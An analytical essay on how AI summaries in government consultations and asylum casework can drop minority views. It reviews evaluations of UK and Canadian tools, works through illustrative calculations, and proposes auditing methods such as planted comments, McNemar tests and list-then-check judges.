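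Suppose 10% of the people who reply to a consultation hold a certain view. A department summarizes the replies, turns the summary into a briefing, and cuts the briefing down to a note for the minister. Suppose also that each stage multiplies the view's odds by the same factor. The odds start at 10/90, or 0.111. With a factor of 0.6, they fall to 0.067 after the first stage, a share of 6.3%. The table also shows a much milder loss, with a factor of 0.95.

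| Stage | View's share if the factor is 0.6 | View's share if the factor is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 10% | 10% |
| Summary | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| Briefing | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| Note for the minister | 2.3% | 8.7% |

If the department reports only views with a share of at least 5%, the larger loss keeps this view out of the minister's briefing note, although one person in ten held it.

Both factors are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much a view loses at each stage inside a real department. With the milder factor, the view would have to go through 15 stages to fall below the 5% threshold, and no department summarizes anything 15 times. But a view that starts at 5.2% would fall below it after one mild stage. Small biases like those in most of these experiments therefore matter mainly for views that are already close to a threshold. Officials choose the threshold, so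 they can lower it or make exceptions.

The calculation also assumes that every stage works against the same view. A civil servant who knows the subject might notice that the view is missing and restore it. But shortening a report can also remove a view entirely, as in Canada, where the web version left out the public's scepticism.

### Whether different offices miss the same things

Offices can sometimes make up for each other's mistakes. Suppose ten offices each receive comments reporting the same problem, and each office's summary has a 0.3 probability of missing it. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten summaries miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, so at least one office will almost certainly learn of the problem.

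If all ten offices use the same model and prompt on similar comments, they may all miss the same problem. In the worst case, their errors are identical, and all ten miss it 30% of the time. Each summary is no less accurate, but the chance that no office notices the problem is about 50,000 times higher than if their errors were independent.

Most governments probably fall somewhere in between. If the ten offices use models from three companies, and offices using the same company's model always fail together, the probability that all ten miss the problem is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. However, even if one office notices the problem, it may not be the one that can fix it.

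*What Matters to an LLM?* provides the most relevant evidence on whether models select the same information. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models summarize each document at several fixed lengths and counted how often each piece of information appeared. If a fact appears even in the shortest summaries, the model treats it as important. The models converged on consistent patterns, which were very different from those of older summarizing software. They also resembled other models from the same family more than models of the same size. So a government that buys from several companies should get some variety, but less than if the models' errors were independent. Buying a large and a small model from the same company would add less variety than buying from different companies.

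Ten good civil servants would choose many of the same main points, so agreement between models isn't a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when the models all leave out the same thing that officials need. Two earlier results suggest that this happens. In DeliberationBank, all 18 models represented unusual opinions less well than others, by similar amounts, and in the occupation experiment, all eight models had a gap between the two jobs. But these are averages, and the models could have the same average gap while losing different comments.

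Research on how AI models find news, rather than summarize it, suggests that they share some biases but not others. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three models with web search for the latest news on 24 topics every day for a week in May 2025 and compared the results with Google News.

| | Links returned | Different websites | Average number of outlets per topic |
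|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 |

All three models drew on fewer outlets than Google News did, though Gemini's difference in the last column wasn't statistically significant. This was partly because they returned fewer links, but GPT-4o-Mini returned almost as many links as Google News, from fewer than half as many websites. GPT-4o-Mini favoured right-leaning outlets, Claude leaned slightly to the right and favoured official and civil-society sites, and Gemini leaned modestly to the left.

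Huang and colleagues found a similar mixture in news summaries. Model families leaned in different directions, but every model gave the centre too little space. If consultation summaries follow the same pattern, using several models would help counter political lean but would do less to recover content that all the models tend to drop.

Government purchasing also affects this. In 2025 the UK's Consult ran on GPT-4o, the same model behind the asylum tool, while the Department for Transport chose Google's Gemini. A single tool for every department would be cheaper to build and easier to inspect, but it would make the same mistakes everywhere.

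### Whether readers notice

Readers can't easily notice an omission without seeing the source, and a well-written summary gives them little reason to look. Several studies cited in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that evaluators often prefer AI summaries to human ones. In one of the older comparisons, *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024), AI summaries of scientific papers received 83% of the votes for best summary. Random voting would have given them 67%, because each evaluator chose among two AI summaries and one written by a person. The evaluation covered only 30 papers. These results give only weak support to the claim that readers don't notice omissions, because preferring a summary doesn't show that a reader missed its gaps.

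The Home Office figures are more relevant. Specialists checked 203 summaries after the rollout, and 45 (22%) failed. They then gave a second review to 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 (15% of the original sample) failed again. If that lower rate held for all 70,000 cases, about 10,000 summaries would have been unfit for use. According to Illingworth, the inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven reports in four months.

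This is a rough comparison, because the sample may not have been typical and the estimate of 70,000 is based on the Home Office's average caseload. Illingworth also cautions that people rarely use voluntary reporting channels, so the low number of reports doesn't prove that caseworkers overlooked the faults. Some probably noticed a fault, relied on the transcript and didn't bother to report it. Even so, the Home Office would learn very little about its summaries from the reports it did receive.

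The 22% also doesn't measure how often summaries omit facts. A summary fails if the specialists find it unhelpful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't fail a summary on its own. An accurate, readable summary could therefore pass even if it left out the central event of someone's claim, unless a specialist found it unhelpful for that reason.

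*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), based on a six-month investigation by the digital rights organization Open Rights Group, treats the newer failure rates as evidence that the tool performs worse than it did in the pilot. That may be true, but the specialists may also have used a stricter test than the one behind the pilot's 9%. Open Rights Group found the procedure for failing a summary unclear. It also reports that 23% of caseworkers weren't fully confident in the summaries, but this figure appears to come from the pilot survey, which had only 26 responses, so it represents about six people.

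The applicant who gave the interview is the person most likely to notice an omission. But according to Alsherif and Deen, applicants can't see or correct the AI summaries, and the government doesn't tell them that it has used AI on their case. Three barristers concluded in March 2026 that parts of this practice are probably unlawful, particularly where applicants don't know about the tools (EIN, *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*). No court has ruled on the question, and Open Rights Group, which published the opinion, is campaigning against the tools.

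The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions, that it regularly monitors the tools, and that it will publish new evaluations.

Consultation summaries are easier to check if the government publishes the replies. Readers found gaps in Canada's official summary within months, but they were academics and journalists with time to compare it with the replies. A busy official who receives only the summary would find it much harder to notice what is missing.

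### From attention to decisions

Evidence that AI summaries change decisions comes mainly from shopping. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four older models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. On average, about 22% of the summaries changed the text's sentiment. For the news interviews, 9% to 13% of summaries turned a negative text neutral, and 7% to 9% turned a neutral text negative.

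These figures don't measure how the texts affect readers. Alessa and colleagues assume that changes in framing affect people, because earlier psychological research found that wording can change people's choices. A related paper from the same research, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, adds an experiment with shoppers, who were more willing to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

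The purchase experiment suggests that summaries can influence quick decisions by people with little other information, such as a shopper who reads one short text about a headset and has nobody to argue with. This could include a junior official sorting letters. The experiment is weak evidence about ministers, who have advisers, a budget, a party and usually an opinion before reading a summary. It also concerns the tone of a summary more than missing facts.

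Even full attention may not change a decision. The EPA knew about the mass comment campaigns aimed at it, but gave them no substantive response. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes how Britain's Ministry of Justice split the probation service in 2014 and gave part of its work to private companies, without a pilot and despite objections from probation staff. Ending the contracts early cost taxpayers £467 million. A better summary of the objections might not have helped, because the ministry had heard them.

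Omissions probably affect outcomes most directly where the law requires officials to respond to public comments. The Supreme Court paused the EPA's air-pollution rule over a concern the agency had left unanswered. Nobody has blamed AI for that, but a summarizer that dropped such a comment could cause a similar failure, whether or not officials cared about the issue.

Researchers could test the connection directly by giving some officials a summary that includes a particular warning, giving others the same summary without it, and asking each group to list the issues that need a decision. If the groups made the same list, the warning may have reached the officials some other way, or may not have mattered to them. This experiment wouldn't show what happens over months of meetings and lobbying, but it would be closer to politics than an experiment about headsets.

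### Human filters, unread mail and other routes

People also filter information badly. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues (2019) found that senior staff in the US Congress misjudged what constituents wanted, so members were getting a distorted picture of public opinion from their staff before AI summaries existed.

Human errors aren't always independent, either. Gilbert, who worked in the British government, describes watching "four blokes from the same school" write a policy overnight in Downing Street. If they shared the same blind spots, asking all four was not much better than asking one. Gilbert also describes the Ministry of Justice telling prison staff in 2022 to stop calling prisoners "residents". Since the 1960s, researchers had studied how labels affect people who have committed crimes, and Gilbert presumes that nobody making the decision had read their work.

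A fair test would compare AI summaries with what would happen without them, and without them, many public comments might not be read at all. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), Noveck writes that governments already collect more input than they can process, and that residents' ideas disappear into "bureaucratic silence". If nobody would have read 10,000 letters, an AI summary that omits a third of their points still gives officials the other two-thirds.

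That defence doesn't apply to work that officials used to read in full, such as asylum transcripts, because a summary saves them time but gives them no information they wouldn't otherwise have had. It is also weaker if the summary makes officials believe they have heard everyone. Officials with a pile of unread letters know they haven't read them, but they may stop looking once they have a list of ten themes.

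People can also reach officials through the press, lobbyists and the courts, as Jones and Baumgartner would expect, so AI summaries are unlikely to hide a major controversy. For example, if a summary left out an industry association's main argument, the association would probably call the department the next day.

The village pharmacist from the earlier example is less likely to have a lobbyist, a lawyer or a journalist's number. An omission therefore does more harm to people whose only contact with government is a written comment. These are often the people a consultation is supposed to reach, since officials can already hear from the others.

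The other routes could also become less independent. If officials, journalists and lobbyists all use similar models to find and summarize the news, they may all miss the same stories. The narrower range of outlets in the study by Minici and colleagues makes this possible, but nobody has shown that it happens inside government.

### Steering a summary on purpose

Someone who wants a particular summary can ask for it. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3, summarize 200 decisions of Switzerland's highest court. They prompted the models to summarize each decision as a judge, as a lawyer for either side, and with no assigned role.

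In a first test, another model compared o1's summaries with neutral ones from a Swiss law blog and scored o1's omissions for bias on a scale from 0 to 10. Summaries for the judge averaged 6.5, those for the prosecutor 6.6, and those for the other lawyers 7.0 to 7.1. The differences are small but statistically significant, and repeating the same prompt didn't significantly change the scores. Even the summaries for the judge scored high, which suggests that the scoring model was harsh or that o1 and the blog's writers chose different points.

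The lawyers' summaries were predictably more one-sided, because most of their prompts asked for arguments that supported the client. Instructions to be balanced didn't remove the one-sidedness, which is more worrying for government. A department could ask for a "balanced summary for the team delivering this policy" and still get one that leaves out some of the opponents' facts.

Cho and colleagues also warn that models may infer a user's role from earlier conversations. If an adviser spends a month using a chatbot to write speeches supporting a bill and then asks it to summarize the objections, the chatbot might give more space to those that are easiest to answer, without being asked to. The experiment didn't test this. Starting a new conversation without stored history would be a simple precaution.

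Choosing the model is another way to steer attention. In the browser study, Perplexity Comet's summaries kept strong anger far more often than Microsoft Edge's did. An official who wanted a controversy to look calmer could pick Edge instead of writing a biased prompt, and could defend the choice on other grounds, such as cost or security.

The simplest method is to ask for several summaries and keep the most convenient one. Suppose each summary independently has a 70% chance of including an awkward objection. An official who requests ten has a 97% chance of getting at least one that omits it (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Every word in that summary could be accurate, and the prompt could be neutral.

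Human summarizers can do all of this too, and ministers have always been able to ask for a more favorable draft. But a civil servant who is asked for one might object or tell someone. With a chatbot, one person can produce and discard nine drafts in a few minutes without involving a colleague.

None of the evidence from Britain or Canada shows that officials steered a summary in this way. Outsiders would have difficulty finding out, because the Home Office has refused to disclose the asylum tool's prompts and the Canadian government hasn't published the prompts used for its consultation report. Even if they could read the prompts, they wouldn't know how many drafts an official had thrown away.

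## How to audit summaries and reduce what they lose

An audit has to start from the original replies, because nobody can tell from a summary alone what it omits. The auditor also has to rerun the summarizing tool on altered copies of those replies, because one summary isn't enough to tell whether the tool omitted a point by chance or does so regularly.

### Choosing a standard and listing the points

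Before anyone looks at the summary, the auditors should write down which standard of fairness it has to meet, such as giving each view space in proportion to the number of people who expressed it, or including every distinct argument once. Auditors who choose later can pick a standard the summary already meets.

Next, people who haven't seen the summary read a random sample of replies and list every distinct point. The sample should come from the original replies, before any software removes near-duplicates, skips other languages or cuts off long text.

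The right sample size depends on how rare a view the auditors want to catch. If a share p of replies contains the view, then for a random sample of n replies

chance of catching the view = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a view in 1% of replies and a sample of 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%.

| Share of replies with the view | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Chance with a sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | almost 100% |
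| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |

These chances apply to one view at a time. If 20 different views each appear in 1% of replies, a sample of 300 replies will contain 19 of them on average, but the chance that it contains all 20 is about 37%. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 600.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a calculator for how many replies to read. In its example, staff who expect 15 main themes would need to read 120 replies to be 95% confident of seeing them all. But the calculator assumes that each theme appears in at least 5% of replies. A sample of 120 would have a 30% chance of missing a view that appears in only 1%. The department's reviewers took an average of 160 minutes per 100 replies, so reading 300 would take one person about a working day.

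A random sample will probably miss a point that only one person raises. If one of 10,000 respondents notices that a rule contradicts the statute that authorizes it, a sample of 300 replies has a 3% chance of including that person's reply. Auditors have to look for such points in other ways, for example by reading every reply from a technical body or every reply that outlier software flags.

Two people should then check each listed point against the summary and mark it as kept, softened or missing, without knowing who made the point. Suppose they check 40 points from supporters of a proposal and 40 from opponents, and the summary omits 8 of the supporters' points and 20 of the opponents'. The gap of 30 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With only 10 points per side and the same percentages, the gap would be 1.5 times its standard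 error, and chance could easily explain it. Auditors should also compare points that similar numbers of people made, because the summary may be omitting opponents' points because few people made them.

### Comparing the summary with alternatives

Auditors need a baseline to judge a summary that omits a third of the listed points, because any one-page summary of a large consultation will omit many. They can draw random extracts of the same length and count how many of the points those include. The lengths have to match because the verdict on Canada's official summaries reversed when Mahajan compared them with text of equal length.

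Random text is a low standard, so the audit also needs a summary by a person who had the same replies, instructions and word limit, and a realistic deadline. A civil servant given a month might easily beat the model, but the agency may only have had a week. The people who check the points shouldn't know which summary came from the model, in case they judge one more harshly.

### Shuffling, swapping and planting

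The auditors can now rerun the tool on altered copies of the replies, changing one thing at a time. They should first shuffle the replies several times and see which points appear in only some of the summaries. They also need several runs with the order unchanged, because a model can summarize the same input differently from run to run, and some points will appear or disappear for that reason alone.

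In an identity swap, auditors change the name, job or other personal detail attached to a comment and compare the resulting summaries. Before comparing them, they should delete these details from the summaries so that a repeated job title doesn't distort the scores.

Planting a view is the most direct test because the auditors know what the summary should contain. They add an invented comment to a test copy of the data and check whether the summary includes its point. This could fill a gap in the research on dialect. For example, one test copy could include "The water is usually brown, and nobody fixes it," and another could include the same complaint in African American English. A summary would pass if it reported that the problem keeps coming back.

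Suppose the auditors run both versions 40 times, each time with a new random set of surrounding replies that the two versions share. These results are invented:

| | Point appears in B's summary | Point missing from B's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Point appears in A's summary | 15 | 12 |
| Point missing from A's summary | 2 | 11 |

The exact McNemar test ignores the 26 pairs in which both summaries included the point or both omitted it. It asks how surprising a 12–2 split would be in the other 14 if each were a coin toss. There are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sequences of 14 tosses, and 1 + 14 + 91 = 106 of them have two heads or fewer. Doubling that, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives

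p = 2 × 106 / 16,384 = 0.013

A split this uneven would therefore happen by chance about once in 77 audits. The auditors should also report the size of the effect. Here, 27 of 40 summaries kept the point when it was in standard English and 17 of 40 kept it when it was in dialect, a difference of 25 percentage points.

A p-value of 0.013 is weaker evidence if the auditors ran many tests. If they test 20 planted comments and there is no real bias, about one test would fall below 0.05 by chance. A simple correction is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0025, and a p-value of 0.013 would not meet it. Forty runs with one comment also don't show how other comments would be treated, so auditors who want a finding about the dialect should plant many different complaints.

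Repeated runs also show how reliable a good result is. If a planted point appears in all 20 summaries, the tool could still omit it up to 14% of the time. A tool with that omission rate would include the point in all 20 summaries about 5% of the time.

### Why model judges miss omissions

Reading and checking take time, so agencies will want a second model to do the checking. The evidence for using a general-purpose model as the judge is poor. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gave general-purpose models the same summaries and instructions as the human raters. The models' ratings never correlated above 0.4 with people's, where 1 is a perfect match. On the overall comparison, DeliberationJudge, the small model trained on human ratings, reached about 0.48, while the next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20.

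A correlation of 0.48 explains about 23% of the variation in how people ranked the summaries. Part of the rest is personal taste, since only one person rated each item, and no judge could have predicted all of it. DeliberationJudge may be better at comparing summarizing models than at scoring individual summaries. Its ranking of five models had a correlation of 0.60 with people's ranking on representativeness, but a random ranking would do at least that well about 18% of the time.

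LLM judges are particularly weak at catching omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check AI-written notes of medical consultations against the transcript. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a sound note and a copy with one fault. They removed a fact in 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202.

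They then tried eight versions of a judge. Counting ties as half, the judges scored the faulty note below the sound one 79% to 94% of the time when the fault was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. Two of the designs had the same weakness when rerun on a Gemini model.

In practice, a judge sees one note and has no complete copy to compare it with. Without one, no version of the judge could reliably tell notes with omissions from complete ones. Changing the prompt's wording, asking for a score instead of a yes or no, taking eight votes, and letting software rewrite the prompt mostly made the judges more likely or less likely to flag any note, whether or not it had omissions.

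Fox and colleagues argue that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it no text to examine. They instead have the model list the facts in the transcript, then check whether the note contains each one. They built this as separate steps and also as a single long prompt.

| Method | Notes with an omission it flagged | Sound notes it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge, eight votes | 42.3% | 32.1% |
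| Scoring judge, eight votes | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List, then check, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List, then check, in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The remedy is an improvement, but it still missed most of the omissions. It did worst when a fact was missing from its proper place but mentioned in passing elsewhere in the note. The researchers work for Composo, a company that evaluates AI output, and they ran the ordinary judges on low-cost settings that didn't let them reason. The single prompt was allowed to reason, and it performed barely better than chance when it wasn't. A newer judge that reasons at length might therefore do better than the eight in the test. People aren't reliable either, but they may miss omissions and other errors at more similar rates. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of both.

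A consultation audit can work from the points that people found in the sample. A model can help by answering a narrow question about each one, such as "Does this summary mention exhaust damage to church frescoes?" The Department for Transport similarly used a model to judge whether a theme from its tool matched one from a human analyst. It first tested the model against human decisions, where it scored 0.8 out of 1. Imbue, an AI company that analysed comments to a US agency, also found yes-or-no questions more reliable than asking a model to list the concerns.

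Checking summaries against a list can produce false alarms. When Fox and colleagues tried a crude list of about 62 facts per consultation, it flagged 98.7% of the sound notes, because no real note contains everything said in a conversation. People therefore need to mark which points matter, using the standard they wrote at the start. A judge may also rely too heavily on an incomplete list. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges checked whether cited documents were still in force, using a record of which ones had been replaced. After the researchers removed entries from the record, the judges caught fewer outdated citations than they had with no record at all. Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete mostly fixed this for three of the four judges, though their false alarms also returned. An auditor should likewise label the list as coming from a sample.

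### How Consult compared with human analysts

The UK government has published evaluations of Consult, its theme-sorting tool, against human analysts. The Incubator for AI, the government team that builds Consult, carried them out. They mainly tested how well the tool assigns replies to themes, using a score called F1:

F1 = 2 / (1/recall + 1/precision)

Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool also assigned, and precision is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted. If a reviewer gives a reply the themes "cost" and "safety" and the tool gives it only "cost", recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

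Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on the Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool's average F1 was 0.76, and reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60% of replies. In a larger test, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to a consultation on disability benefits. The tool scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other (Incubator for AI, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025).

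The second comparison is biased in the tool's favor because reviewers saw Consult's themes and changed the ones they disagreed with, instead of sorting the replies from scratch. Two people who edit the same draft will usually differ more from each other than either differs from the draft, because two sets of edits separate them. In this test, a single reviewer left 73% of answers unchanged. If two such reviewers edited independently, both would leave an answer unchanged only 53% of the time. In fact, the two reviewers gave identical themes for 65% of answers, presumably because they sometimes made the same correction. The result shows that reviewers mostly accepted the tool's work, but not that it sorts replies better than a person would.

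The tool's scores were less stable on replies to a campaign run through another website. In the first round, it scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two groups of reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a second round with one reviewer per answer, it scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI called the findings encouraging but didn't explain the increase.

High agreement on themes is weak evidence about rare views. Common themes dominate an average score, and officials care mostly about the ranking of themes, which can stay the same even when the AI misses many of the replies that belong to small themes. In the Scottish consultation's second question, the rarest of the ten themes ranked last in both Consult's count and the reviewers' count, but the published corrections imply that Consult found only five of the ten replies that reviewers assigned to it. Consult missed only one reply in 12 for another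 rare theme, so this question can't show that small themes always fare worse. The benefits evaluation left themes with under 5% of replies out of its ranking test, on the grounds that they would affect the overall interpretation less.

The scores also can't show whether the list of themes was complete. The Scottish evaluation had a label, "Other", for replies whose reasons weren't on the list. Consult used it 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded people who gave a reason as having given none.

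Not all of the 793 were new points. Reviewers sometimes used "Other" for general negativity, or because they had overlooked a suitable theme. They also said later that most of the missing themes had been in the model's original long list, so those points were lost when the list was shortened and edited, not when the model first processed the replies. Makinson and colleagues suggest keeping more of the long list, which would take little work.

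In the benefits evaluation, reviewers marked 4.5% of answers "None of the above", an option Consult didn't have. The Incubator for AI reasonably took this as reassurance that the list included the common themes. But 4.5% of the 70,738 answers in that round is about 3,200, and an official looking for rare problems might want to start with those.

These findings matter more when officials don't read every reply. The UK government announced in 2025 that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials manually reviewing every reply. Officials would still review the themes and could search the replies through a dashboard, but they would see the tool's mistaken uses of "No Reason Given" only if they looked for them.

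### A blind test at the Department for Transport

The Department for Transport gave its own tool a harder test, in which human analysts worked without seeing the tool's answers. Across 11 questions, the tool found about 75% of the 165 themes the analysts identified, ranging from 57% to 85% by question. In live consultations, where reviewers started from the tool's themes, it found 90%. Its scores for sorting replies were 0.75 in the blind test and 0.93 in live use. The live tests used different questions and some newer models, so the tool's influence on reviewers doesn't explain the whole gap, but the blind figures are a better guide to what the tool misses on its own.

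In the blind test, only half of the tool's themes matched one that people had found. The department points out that the rest could be inventions, minor points or real themes that people had missed. An auditor's list could also miss real themes, so it would be sensible to check the model's unmatched themes before treating the human list as complete.

The tool also runs a separate search for rare points that might matter to policy, which the department calls "golden insights". The design is promising because a rare point doesn't have to compete with common ones for a place on the main list. But the evidence that it works is weak. In a consultation on driving test bookings, with an average of 25,600 replies per question, the tool scored 100% for finding these points, which means that reviewers added none of their own. But reviewers had read only a random sample, and if ten people had made a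 point that the tool missed, a sample of 120 would have had about a 5% chance of including any of them.

Both government teams also checked whether their tools served some groups worse than others. In the benefits consultation, reviewers changed the tool's themes for 27.0% of answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% from people who didn't, and "None of the above" was equally common in both groups. The Department for Transport compared 3,612 answers by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language and found no systematic disadvantage. But all of those participants came from an online research panel, and only seven had no formal qualifications. The department also checked only how the tool sorted answers into themes that people had already listed, and a group's concerns are more likely to be lost while the list is being made.

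### Changing how the tool writes the summary

One remedy is to prompt the model to count how often each opinion appears before it writes the summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that does this. It can improve coverage of minority opinions with larger models, but works less consistently with small ones, which may miscount. An agency can avoid that problem by using ordinary software to add up the opinion labels.

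Aghaebe and colleagues go further and have software, rather than the model that writes the summary, decide what to include. In their test on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, a model recorded whether each critic liked or disliked seven aspects of a film, such as its plot and pacing. Software then worked out the overall verdict that disagreed least with the critics taken together, and a language model turned the result into prose. Strong models like GPT-5 could represent disagreement reasonably well without this help, but others did much worse. When the software made the decisions, weaker models scored about as well as stronger ones.

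The merging rule still determines which opinions a summary includes. Suppose 70 critics praise a film's pacing and 30 criticize it. Software that minimizes total disagreement would call the pacing good, because that contradicts 30 critics rather than 70, and the summary would omit the 30 critics' view. Software that minimizes the largest disagreement with any one critic would rate "good" and "bad" equally, since each completely contradicts somebody, and averaging the two would give "mixed". But the result would also be "mixed" if the critics were divided 99 to 1, so government summaries would need to include the counts alongside the verdict. They would also need a way to add new subjects, because a fixed list of seven would leave out somebody's comment about church frescoes.

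A related method is to process each contribution separately before combining them. This reduced the neglect of middle speakers in the European Parliament experiment, but it takes more computing time, and the final merge can still drop points.

Quotations can preserve the urgency and first-hand detail that paraphrase tends to lose. In Mahajan's revised audit of the Canadian summaries, extracts that software chose for coverage did better than the official text, though a full page of extracts might be harder to read. It would be easy to try a mixed format, with a short summary followed by ten extracts that software picks to represent the replies the summary matches worst.

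Links from each claim to its sources help readers check what the summary includes, though few users opened them in the school-zone project. Links also can't reveal an omission, because a missing claim has no link. The tool would help more if it listed the summary sentences that represent each reply and showed staff the replies with none. The Department for Transport's tool has a related optional step, which flags unusual replies and can look for concrete proposals, personal experiences or technical expertise.

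Contributors are well placed to notice when their own point is missing. An agency could send a draft to 300 randomly chosen contributors and ask each whether it includes their main point. If all of them answered and 60 said no, the share of all contributors who would say no is probably between about 16% and 25%. Many wouldn't answer, though, and annoyed people might be more likely to reply. Some would also say no because the summary didn't agree with them. The question should ask them to name the missing point, so that staff can check it against the text. Neither the Consult evaluations nor the Department for Transport's tried this.

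### Disclosure, raw replies and purchasing

Outsiders can repeat these tests only if the government discloses how it made the summary. The most useful details to disclose are the model's name and version, the prompts, the number of drafts, the unedited output and a record of what officials later changed.

British public bodies already disclose some of this. The UK government's public record for Consult gives the responsible official's job title and describes the processing steps. The Independent Commission that reviewed the water industry said in its interim summary that it had used an AI-assisted tool, and that an evaluation had compared a sample of the tool's results with human reviewers' work. A description of the tool doesn't show how it performed on a particular consultation, so an agency should publish the audit results with the summary, including the points the auditors found missing.

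Publishing the replies lets other people make their own lists. The Scottish Government's *Regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* (2024), the consultation used in the first live test of Consult, has a page of responses from people who agreed to publication. Asking for consent is right, but the withheld replies may not be a random subset. Someone who describes a botched procedure or a dispute with an employer has more reason to refuse than a trade association does. An outside audit could therefore miss the testimony that a summary is most likely to oversimplify, so somebody with access to all the replies should draw the main sample.

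US agencies that buy these tools can't rely on FedRAMP, the federal security certification for cloud services, to check for fairness. A certified service could still drop dissenting comments more often than supportive ones. An agency could write fairness tests into its contract, requiring the supplier to run planted comments through the complete tool, let the agency rerun old consultations, and give notice before changing the model. This might work better than adding fairness tests to FedRAMP, because the same model can behave differently with another prompt or another kind of comment.

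The notice matters because results from one version may not carry over to the next. The Department for Transport found that small changes in a prompt could affect the output, and its staff had to rewrite the prompts and re-evaluate the tool whenever they upgraded the model.
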